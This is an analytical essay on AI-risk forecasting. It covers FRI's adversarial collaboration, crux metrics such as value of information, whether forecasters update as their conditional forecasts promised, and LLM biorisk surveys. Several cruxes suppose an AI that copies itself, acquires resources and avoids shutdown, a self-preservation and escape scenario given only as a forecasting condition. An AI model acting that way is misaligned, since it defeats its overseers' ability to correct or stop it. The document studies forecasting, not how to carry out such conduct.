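The eight superforecasters had already taken part in FRI's 2023 study of the two camps. FRI called it an *adversarial collaboration*, meaning that people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the 11 concerned participants worked on it for a median of 31 hours and the 11 sceptics for a median of 80. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

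Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four a fuller treatment of about an hour. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of that small movement had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

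The two groups' lists of cruxes show why eight weeks of argument moved them so little. These are the median shares of maximum VOI for some of the questions that mattered most to either side, all due by 2030:

| Crux | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
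| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

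For each side, the question due by 2030 with the highest crux value was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants weren't simply following the crowd. If people whose reasoning you trust have become much more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something worrying. But this kind of crux reveals very little about the forecaster's own picture of AI, because it gives no mechanism that could lead to catastrophe or prevent it. A critic therefore has almost nothing to examine, even if the question has the highest crux value in the study.

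In the rest of the list, the sceptics were interested in lethal technologies because many of them argued that killing every human being is extremely hard. The concerned group cared most about whether anyone could make powerful AI systems safe. Settling one group's main uncertainties would therefore do little to persuade the other.

### Will the answer bring two people closer?

VOI concerns one person at a time. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much two people can expect the answer to a crux to reduce their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The METR question, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions, was the best crux for 49 of those pairs, and no other question was best for nearly as many.

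The calculation for the middle pair, whom the study calls Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned), runs as follows:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if there is a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is none | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about the chance of a finding, so FRI uses a compromise of 22.17%, the probability given by the geometric mean of their odds. It measures their disagreement in logarithmic terms, as the sum of what Blake would gain by adopting Yael's forecast if Yael were right and what Yael would gain by adopting Blake's if Blake were right. By this measure, they can expect their disagreement to shrink by 5.35%.

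Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. They seem to have reduced the gap in points by 5.35%, which isn't quite the same thing. Weighting the two gaps in the table by the compromise probability gives 21.66. By either calculation, the best crux that 22 people found in two months would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

Nearly all the movement behind the small gain is Yael's, because Blake barely moves whatever METR finds. But a coherent forecaster can't expect to become less worried on average, so with Yael's own 31.5% probability of a finding, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Only Blake, who thinks a finding is less likely, expects Yael's forecast to fall, to an average of 21.1%. The predicted agreement therefore comes from their different estimates of how likely C is, and hardly at all from a shared view of what C would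 mean.

The same thing can push people apart. Another concerned participant, Riley, put the risk at 30%, falling to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rising to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic, Claire, put it at 0.0000001% in either case. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would become less worried, while Claire thought there was a 1% chance. If Claire's estimate is right, Riley's forecast will probably rise to about 34%, moving further from Claire's. For this middle pair, FRI expected the answer to increase disagreement by about 10%.

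*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure of this effect that FRI is exploring, called "counterpart credences". It would show how far one group should expect to move if the other is right about a crux's probability. Using Blake's 15% lowers Yael's forecast by an average of 1.8 points, while using Yael's 31.5% raises Blake's by an average of less than 0.004 points. This is useful for checking forecasts because the probability of C is an unconditional forecast, which will be scored whether or not C happens. The measure still relies on Yael's stated conditional forecasts of 30.5% and 19.4%, which may be wrong.

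### A mistaken forecast can have a high crux value

Every number in the formula comes from the forecaster, so an error in P(U|C) can make a crux look more valuable than it is. Suppose the concerned forecaster exaggerated by saying that C would cut the risk to 1% instead of 6.2%. With P(U) and P(C) unchanged, the crux's value would rise from 5.2% of the maximum to 9.9%. Someone paid according to their own crux values would earn the most by claiming that a single event will settle the question. VOI is therefore useless for scoring forecasters, although it uses the same logarithms as a logarithmic score.

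The formula also ignores whether C raises or lowers the risk. A forecaster who put the risk at 47% if C happened and 19.5% if it didn't would get a crux value of 5.2%, the same as the concerned forecaster, who thinks C would cut the risk to 6.2%. Both would consider C important, but they would disagree about whether to hope for it.

In FRI's study, the most valuable question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Its median crux value was 8.93% of the maximum. Six of the 11 participants thought such growth would lower the risk of catastrophe, and five thought it would raise it. Some saw the growth as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming. A researcher who looked only at the crux values would conclude that the group had found something it agreed on.

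Even within the same group, a condition's effect on the forecast could reverse direction with little change in the crux value. One question was whether AI would cause two separate events with large and increasing numbers of deaths by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median risk of catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the more carefully worded one-hour version, the figures were 17% and 23%. The median crux value was 0.18% of the maximum in the ten-minute version and 0.22% in the one-hour version.

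Either answer is defensible, because deadly accidents would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people thought but might also frighten governments into action. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the conditional-trees study, raised this point about administrative disempowerment, which the experts thought would nearly double the risk of extinction. FRI replied that very few experts had answered, and that this kind of warning might provoke a weaker reaction than mass deaths or be harder to recover from. It also pointed to the one-hour result, in which the concerned group forecast a lower risk after escalating accidents.

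The METR question also shows how unstable these answers are, because FRI asked it twice with almost the same wording. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. The sceptics' median crux value rose from 0.05% of the maximum to 0.90%. Not everyone answered every question, which may explain part of the change. By contrast, the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study gave broadly similar answers in the quick and slow surveys.

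Such noise matters more when researchers pick the best crux from a long list. The 5.29% and 9.53% figures are medians of each participant's highest value among dozens of questions, most of which received ten minutes' thought. A hasty overestimate of how much C would matter is more likely to be chosen as someone's "best crux" than a hasty underestimate, so both figures are probably too high.

### Unlikely conditions and overlapping ones

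Forecasters give little weight to events they don't expect. The sceptics' median risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused the escalating deaths described above. But they thought this only 0.25% likely, and the question's median crux value was 0.01% of the maximum. A government might reasonably care more about that thirteenfold increase than about any of the sceptics' top cruxes.

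Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also list *red flags* and *green flags*, events that would greatly raise or lower a group's forecast however unlikely they are. The escalating deaths are a red flag for the sceptics. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem is a green flag for the concerned group, whose median risk would fall from 25% to 2%, although they gave it only a 5% chance. Flags include the forecasts that VOI obscures, but they need a limit on how improbable an event can be. Otherwise the best red flag is always something like "AI has already killed half of humanity", which is too obvious to be useful. Interviewees in the conditional-trees study drifted towards dramatic, improbable events even though FRI had asked for ones that were at least 10% likely.

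An unlikely condition can still have a high crux value (VOI) if it accounts for much of the forecaster's total risk. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that happened. Multiplying the two gives 0.05 percentage points, half of the forecaster's total risk of 0.1%. This can be useful for examining the forecaster's reasoning, because it raises the question of why one kind of administrative failure by 2030 should account for half the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100.

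The crux values of separate events also can't simply be added together. If two events always happen together, a forecaster who knows about the first learns nothing new from the second, even if each has a crux value of 5% on its own. Other events matter only in combination. The adversarial collaboration didn't ask participants about combinations, so nobody knows how they would react in 2030 if several of their cruxes came true together. The Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues list this among their unanswered questions and note that the cruxes are presumably related. For example, METR is more likely to find an AI seeking power in a world where AI can also write and deploy new AI by itself.

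McCaslin and colleagues examined combinations of four top questions. Seven superforecasters gave a probability and a risk of extinction for each of the 16 ways the four could turn out. If all four events happened, the group's risk would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, 0.3 times as high. On their own, the four events had raised the risk by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying those factors as if the events were independent gives an increase of more than 1,400 times, which would push a starting risk of 0.1% past 100%. Outliers and different methods of averaging account for some of the discrepancy, but much of it must come from overlap between the events' effects. Few people could keep track of 16 scenarios for more than a handful of topics, and ten cruxes would produce 1,024.

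### What a critic can do with a crux

A reviewer can't tell from a crux value whether a forecast is right, but can dispute the specific numbers behind that value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, includes the example of a sceptic called Eve, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. One question asked whether, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve thinks this is 15% likely and would still put the risk of catastrophe at 3% if it happened, so the question's value of information (VOI) is zero.

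Those numbers let a critic ask why a successful AI-assisted attack on that scale wouldn't change Eve's forecast, rather than say only that 3% seems too low or too high. Perhaps Eve thinks cyberattacks have no bearing on extinction, or expects a stronger response to offset the greater danger. The data contain only the three probabilities, so they don't show Eve's reason.

A zero may also reflect a badly written question. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek power and resources. Yet the median participant on each side gave no value to a question about whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of this. One participant, Wesley, complained that the answer depended entirely on who judged the demonstrations and called the forecast "essentially meaningless". Two people can also picture different events when they read the same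 condition. Someone who already fears AI may read "an AI resists being shut down" and imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory result that only technically meets the condition.

Readers can use forecasters' written explanations to tell these possibilities apart. On the METR question, Xander, from the concerned group, started from a 35% risk and added ten points because a finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Zoe, from the same group, would be slightly less worried, because a finding by 2030 would show that testing was working. James, a sceptic, doubted that a finding would lead to disaster, partly because the AI might have only weak forms of the three abilities and partly because people would strengthen safeguards in response. Anyone who knows how METR tests AI systems, or how companies have responded to earlier warnings, can challenge these claims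 without waiting to see whether METR reports such a finding.

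## Do forecasters update as their conditional forecasts said they would?

When a condition C fails, the forecast conditional on C is void, and a forecaster who meant what they said should move from P(U) to P(U|not C). In the running example, the concerned forecaster should go from 25% to 29.7% and the sceptic from 1% to 0.41%. A researcher can check this by asking the forecasters again once C has failed, without waiting for 2100.

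Suppose the concerned forecaster learns that C has failed, learns nothing else important, and still says 25%. If they were always going to stay at 25% when C failed, their expected later forecast was 0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 25 = 21.2%, well below the 25% they gave. At least one of their numbers was therefore not a settled belief. Perhaps they never thought C mattered much, and gave 6.2% because a questionnaire required a figure. Or perhaps they have said 25% so often that they no longer revise it in response to news.

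The size of the promised move depends heavily on how likely C was:

move if C fails = [P(U) − P(U|C)] × P(C) / (1 − P(C))

For the concerned forecaster this is 18.8 × 0.25 = 4.7 percentage points. FRI's sceptics, who gave a METR finding only a 1% chance, should move from 0.1% to about 0.09% if METR finds nothing, a change too small to distinguish from rounding. So the test works for conditions with a fair chance of happening, but is nearly useless for the rare ones that ordinary scoring already leaves out.

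A condition with a deadline usually fails gradually. If the 20% chance of C is spread evenly over the years to 2030 and C hasn't happened by the halfway point, its chance has fallen to about 10.6%, and the concerned forecaster should already have moved up to 27.2%. People may be bad at this. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a well-known tendency to underestimate how fast risk adds up in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year makes a 63% chance over a century, but someone who averages the years will say 1%. Forecasters who pay too little attention to the length of a period will probably also forget to lower P(C) as the period runs out.

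### Other news arrives too

The conditional forecast covered only what the forecaster would think on learning that C had failed, but by 2030 they will have seen years of news, much of it unrelated to C. If they then say 24%, they may have ignored C's failure, or they may have raised their forecast to 29.7% because of it and lowered it again because governments agreed on strict controls.

The right update also depends on how C fails. METR might test hundreds of AI systems and find them harmless, which would be reassuring. The question could also resolve "no" because METR closed in 2027 for lack of money, which should reassure nobody. P(U|not C) is an average over cases like these, so a careful forecaster's updated probability of U could reasonably be above or below that average.

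Comparing forecasters partly separates the effect of a condition from the effect of other events. In FRI's study, a METR finding would have made Xander more worried and Zoe slightly less. If there is no finding, Xander's forecast should fall and Zoe's should rise a little. An international treaty might lower both forecasts, but Xander's should still fall by more. If both move by the same amount, their different answers about METR probably had little influence on either forecast. A researcher would need many such pairs, since a treaty might happen to impress Xander more than Zoe.

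Another remedy is to ask forecasters just before and just after they learn whether the condition has been met. This suits a condition that is settled on a particular day, such as by an election or the publication of an experiment.

### What experts did when they lost

The best evidence on whether people update in line with their conditional forecasts comes from studies of political experts, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in papers in 1998 and 1999 and in a 2005 book. Tetlock later worked on FRI's studies of AI risk. Before an outcome was known, he asked experts how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work, how likely the outcome was if that account was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival account was correct. Bayes's rule uses these answers to give the confidence each expert should have in their own account once the outcome is known.

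In an invented example, an expert is 80% sure that the Soviet system is stable. The Soviet Union has an 80% chance of surviving the next five years if the expert's view is right, and a 20% chance if the rival view is right. It collapses within the five years. The expert began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of their own view, but a collapse was four times as likely on the rival view, so the odds are now even and the expert's confidence should fall from 80% to 50%. The calculation is the same as for C and U, with the Soviet Union's survival as the condition and the truth of the expert's view as the matter in doubt.

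Experts who lost did not move that far. Tetlock divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. According to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of the book, foxes surprised by a result moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. In the Soviet example, a fox would drop from 80% to about 62%, and a hedgehog only to 74%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in an account that had just done badly.

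Tetlock also collected experts' explanations for standing firm. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists them in its notes on the book: the expert was only off on the timing, it was a close call, or it was bad luck. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* gives an example from forecasts made in 1988 about whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Mistaken experts often said they had been almost right, because the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved Communism, while experts who had been correct very rarely conceded that they had been almost wrong. Other mistaken experts replied that prediction is more or less impossible anyway, even though they had given high probabilities. Overall, experts who were at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time.

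These arguments can have merit. A coup that nearly succeeds is some evidence that the old system had powerful defenders. But the expert in the example had already allowed for bad luck by giving a collapse a 20% chance even if the Soviet system was stable. Citing the failed coup afterwards as a reason not to update counts the same bad luck twice. The excuse about timing has the same flaw, because if C is an event "by 2030", P(U|not C) already covers the possibility that the event happens in 2031.

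When an expert updates less than promised, the shortfall doesn't show whether the promise or the later belief was mistaken. Suppose the expert had overstated the chance of a collapse under the rival account, and the Soviet Union really had a 60% chance of surviving under it. A collapse would then be only twice as likely under the rival account as under the expert's own, and the expert's confidence should fall to 67%, not 50%. An expert who moved less than promised would be correcting an exaggeration. This is unlikely to explain most of what Tetlock found, because the hedgehogs, who moved least, were also the less accurate forecasters. But a reviewer looking at one person's broken promise can't rule it out.

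### Writing the bet down

Tetlock calls this kind of commitment a *reputational bet*. No money changes hands, but an expert who loses the bet and won't change their view should lose credibility. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate these bets in advance, with "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage people to honour them. The name refers to Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who thought a research programme was in decline when its supporters kept explaining away failures and predicted nothing new.

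A simple scorecard for the running example could record the share of the promised move that each person makes. If C fails and the concerned forecaster goes from 25% to 27%, they have made 2 of the promised 4.7 points, or 43%. If they drop to 24% instead, the share is −21%. The two sides could also agree beforehand which excuses to accept, such as whether an event in January 2031 is close enough to count. Nobody could then discover the importance of timing after losing. (The share means very little when the promised move is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a scorecard should leave such cases out.)

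Tetlock and colleagues also found a fair way to handle forecasters' claims that an event almost happened. They used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. By 2022 they could score even the forecasts that looked 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. Assuming that Iran had built a bomb before 2022 increased the specialists' advantage, while assuming that there had been a nuclear war eliminated it. The samples were small and the probability scale was flawed, as Tetlock and colleagues admit, but applying the same near misses to every forecaster is much better than letting those who were wrong choose which ones count.

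### Promises due in 2030

FRI's adversarial collaboration on AI risk contains exactly the numbers that a reputational bet requires. With the data that the Forecasting Research Institute published, anyone can calculate what each participant should say if a crux fails:

| Participant | Crux | Risk when asked | Risk if the crux fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | METR finding | 22.9% | 19.4% |
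| Blake (sceptic) | METR finding | 0.20% | 0.196% |
| Riley (concerned) | Alignment researchers become less worried | 30% | about 34% |
| Eve (sceptic) | Major AI-assisted cyberattacks | 3% | 3% |

We can test Eve's promise not to update on the cyberattack question, as we can Yael's promise to update. If 2030 arrives without such attacks and Eve has lowered the forecast to 1%, citing the lack of attacks, then the question mattered to Eve's forecast after all.

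The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a reason for the promised fall in Yael's forecast. The concerned group would find a negative answer reassuring, because it would mean years of further progress without these dangerous abilities becoming apparent. This reason makes the promise easier to judge than a number alone. If METR finds nothing by 2030 and a concerned participant replies that the dangerous abilities are just taking longer, a reviewer can point out that the group had said it would find such a delay reassuring.

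Riley's crux is more awkward, since it could fail merely because the alignment researchers are as slow to change their minds as Tetlock's hedgehogs. Riley would then become more worried because other people hadn't updated.

In late 2026 it is too early to check whether any of these four people will update as they said they would in the table, because most of FRI's questions can't resolve "no" until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues listed possible next steps for the conditional-trees study, including a follow-up from 2030 to see whether forecasters "update their views in accordance with their expectations".

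That check has some practical difficulties. Participants changed their overall forecasts during the collaboration, and the same person's P(U) can differ from one crux to the next, so the check has to start from the P(U) recorded beside the crux in question. Participants also appear under invented names, so while an outsider can work out how Yael expected to update, only FRI can ask whether Yael still stands by that.

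### A condition that came true early

Another study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about conditions that were met sooner than forecasters expected. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

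*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

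The median expert should therefore, by their own numbers, have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold, years earlier than expected. Asking the same 68 people again would be the best test of whether they did. A later FRI survey is a weaker test. It began after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the threshold, and asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%.

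That looks like a failure to update, but the comparison can't show that any particular forecaster failed to, because the panels were different. Superforecasters made up 30 of the 77. The later question was also slightly broader, because it counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, though this should have raised the answer if it had any effect.

Forecasters also had respectable reasons to stay near 0.3%. The original experts thought safeguards could remove most of the danger. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. Someone who expected such measures by 2028 could accept that o3 matched the virologists without raising their forecast to 1.5%.

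Or the experts may have pictured something more impressive than the condition required. A person asked about an AI that matches top virologists may imagine one that could guide a beginner through making a virus. When a real model meets the condition, they may notice that it has only passed a written test. Their 1.5% would then have been a sincere forecast, but for a more capable AI than the condition described.

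### A trial with the updates recorded in advance

The later survey was part of a more deliberate attempt to record how forecasters said they would update. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI-driven biology, was running a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. It wanted forecasters to register beforehand how various results would change their estimates of biological risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the outcome.

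The trial gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus often used in laboratories. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three. Only 6.6% and 5.2% did, so the models gave no detectable help. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%.

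Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk assuming particular results. The median estimate was 1.3% if half of the beginners succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did. The real result was close to 5%, and the group's later median of 0.2% was close to its conditional forecast. Judged by medians, these forecasters look much better than Tetlock's hedgehogs.

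Medians can hide differences between individual forecasters, however. The 30 people who did not change their risk estimates may have ignored a surprising result, or they may have said all along that the trial would tell them little about outbreaks. Some had expected the models to be of little use, so they had less reason to update. Among the 15 forecasters who predicted the trial best, eight left their estimates unchanged. To tell these cases apart, we would need to compare each person's conditional forecast with their later one, but Parry and colleagues report only changes for groups.

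The second survey also gave forecasters two kinds of news at once: the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Their estimates of biological risk ended up much closer together, which could mean that the evidence had settled some disagreements or that people had moved towards the others' forecasts. Showing the forecasts only after collecting the new answers would have separated the two effects.

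Repeating the trial could provide a better test. Forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site ran the trial again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The median forecaster said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That update would be large enough to detect, and researchers could collect the new forecasts within days of the result.

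### Unlikely conditions do come about

In 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. On AI, both groups gave low odds to what then happened:

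| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts were unconditional, but a gold medal is the sort of event that might be the condition in a question about AI risk. Ordinary scoring gives forecasters little reason to think about a condition with a forecast probability of 2.3%, but the event did happen.

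An unlikely condition is also a far better test of whether forecasters update as they said they would if it occurs than if it doesn't. Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk at 1%, gives condition C a 2.3% chance, and says that C would raise the risk to 5%. If C doesn't happen, their forecast should fall to 0.91%, a change so small that it is hardly worth checking. If C happens, their forecast should increase fivefold, and it will be obvious if it doesn't. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A researcher could ask both groups now how likely they would think extinction was if Bostrom did so, and ask them again if he does.

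The AI results don't mean that low probabilities are usually too low. Many of the tournament's other unlikely events didn't happen, and individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change. Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

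### Keeping a promise to a bad forecast

If the concerned forecaster moves from 25% to 29.7% after C fails, and no other news explains the move, this is good evidence that they meant the 6.2% they gave for the other branch. With 25% for U and 20% for C, only 6.2% fits that move. The evidence isn't precise, because a move to 29% would fit 9% and a move to 30% would fit 5%. A forecaster can also mean a forecast that is badly wrong. If the real risk is 20%, a sceptic who moves from 1% to 0.41%, as they said they would, becomes less accurate.

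Forecasters are sometimes right not to update as they said they would. When o3 matched the virologists, the biosecurity experts may have learned that their 1.5% forecast rested on a mistaken view of AI. If so, Carlsmith's advice to say "oops" applies, and a scorecard that penalized them for following it would reward stubbornness. It would also encourage forecasters to predict small updates, because a prediction like Eve's, that a crux would make no difference, is the easiest to stick to.

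People with good judgement about the near future are not necessarily right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far anyone should trust either camp about 2100, even if that camp turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030. If a camp always updated in line with its conditional forecasts, that would show only that it believed them. The void forecast of 6.2% could still be far from the true chance, because the forecaster's move to 29.7% would look the same either way.

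## Can reviewers judge the rationale for a branch that never happened?

A forecaster can update as promised and still have had poor reasons for the original forecast. Many forecasters write their reasons in a *rationale*, which a reviewer can read whether or not the condition comes about. The reviewer can check its facts and logic as in any other argument. But a conditional rationale also describes a world that may never exist, so the reviewer has to ask how that world would come about and what else would be different in it.

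### The route to the condition

In *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008), a U.S. Army War College guide, the philosopher Noel Hendrickson wants intelligence analysts to write a "back-story" for a condition before they ask what would follow from it. If the condition is that Iran acquires nuclear weapons, for example, Iran might develop them alone, steal the technology from a rival, or press ahead in defiance of United Nations sanctions. Each route suggests different intentions, and therefore different consequences.

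He recommends comparing possible back-stories by how short they are, how likely their first event is, and how few separate chains of events they need, then using the one that does best on most counts as the scenario. This is a poor way to estimate P(U|C), which is an average over every route to C, though it may suit an analyst who has to brief a general. Suppose C is a treaty limiting the training of AI. If the treaty comes about, there is a 60% chance that a disaster prompted it and a 40% chance that diplomacy did. The risk of catastrophe is 12% after a disaster and 3% after diplomacy. P(U|C) is then 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 3% = 8.4%, but a forecaster who imagined only the more likely route would say 12%.

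In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, by contrast, Virmajoki (2020) argues that we should imagine a condition without asking how it would most likely have come about. Virmajoki ate oatmeal for breakfast and considers what would have happened if there had been none. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had finished the oatmeal, Virmajoki would have eaten bread. Virmajoki thinks we should simply imagine the oatmeal gone. This treats the condition as an intervention, do(C), whereas a forecast that treats it as news has to consider the likely routes to it. A reviewer should mark a rationale down if it switches between the two.

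The forecaster's other expectations may also need to change. Hendrickson imagines an analyst with separate ten-year forecasts of American relations with Canada and with Iraq. If Iran gets the bomb, the forecast about Canada may well stand, but the one about Iraq probably won't. He suggests taking the expected events in date order and asking how likely each would be given the back-story and the events already kept. An event stays if it is at least as likely as before, or still likely enough.

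A rationale for one branch should also explain why the other branch is different. "AI companies are getting better at safety" doesn't do this, because it is a reason to expect low risk whether or not C happens. The concerned forecaster needs to explain the gap between 6.2% and 29.7%.

### Six criteria for counterfactual arguments

Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published six criteria in 1996 for judging claims about how history might have gone. Virmajoki's post is a commentary on them. In brief, they are:

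1. *Clarity.* Say exactly what changes and what follows, and change one thing at a time.
2. *Cotenability.* The principles that lead from the condition to the outcome must be consistent with one another and with the condition.
3. *Minimal rewriting of history.* Alter as few well-established facts as possible.
4. *Fit with theory.* Use principles that agree with well-established theories.
5. *Fit with statistics.* Do the same for well-established statistical patterns.
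6. *Projectability.* Work out what else the principles imply, and check that against the real world.

The standard example of a cotenability problem concerns railways. The economist Robert Fogel argued that without them the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century. He argued this partly on the grounds that somebody would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years early ought to predict railways too.

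Virmajoki thinks Elster's criterion can be too strict. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. It is sensible to say that if there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later, even though the doubling rule could never have produced 8,000 at that point. But this is sensible only if somebody added the extra bacteria. A scientist who found 8,000 in the dish should wonder whether these bacteria double every hour at all. Elster's stricter standard therefore suits a forecast of what to expect on learning that C happened, while Virmajoki's looser one suits a forecast of the effects of bringing C about.

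The rule about minimal rewriting excludes questions such as what Napoleon would have done with missiles. Virmajoki replies that a far-fetched change can still show what caused what, although it is harder to evaluate because there are no similar cases to compare. Many conditions in AI risk are far-fetched in this sense. Forecasters usually get these conditions from a questionnaire, so a reviewer should treat an outlandish one as a reason for less certainty and not as a fault in the rationale.

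Theory and statistics rarely settle an argument among experts. Historians have built counterfactuals on the claim that democracies don't fight one another, but critics argue over the samples, the definitions and other possible explanations. Virmajoki points out that if we excluded every theory with contested support, we would have to give up counterfactual reasoning altogether.

Projectability is the most useful criterion for a void branch, because applying it means looking for evidence that already exists. But a prediction may fail because a background assumption is wrong, rather than the principle under test. Virmajoki adds that people who must prepare for the future can't wait for all such tests to finish.

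### Marking a rationale

Suppose the concerned forecaster had written this (invented) rationale for the 6.2%:

> If the United States and China agree by 2030 to let inspectors into every large data centre, I put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.2%, down from 25%. A deadly AI accident will have frightened both governments into agreeing. Inspectors will catch any secret training of dangerous AI, as nuclear inspectors catch secret weapons programmes. AI companies will go on racing each other as they do now, so the public will keep the benefits. Arms treaties usually last for decades.

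| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Fails | The rationale changes two things, an accident and an agreement, and doesn't say what happens when inspectors find a violation. |
| Cotenability | Fails | Governments frightened enough to open their data centres would hardly let companies race as before. |
| Minimal rewriting | Passes | Both countries already accept international inspections of chemical plants. |
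| Fit with theory | Passes | Rivals can more easily keep an agreement if each is able to check on the other. |
| Fit with statistics | Fails | The American–Soviet treaties on anti-ballistic missiles and intermediate-range missiles each lasted about 30 years. This one would have to last 70. |
| Projectability | Passes, but the evidence is unfavourable | The record of nuclear inspections is a fair test, and inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. |

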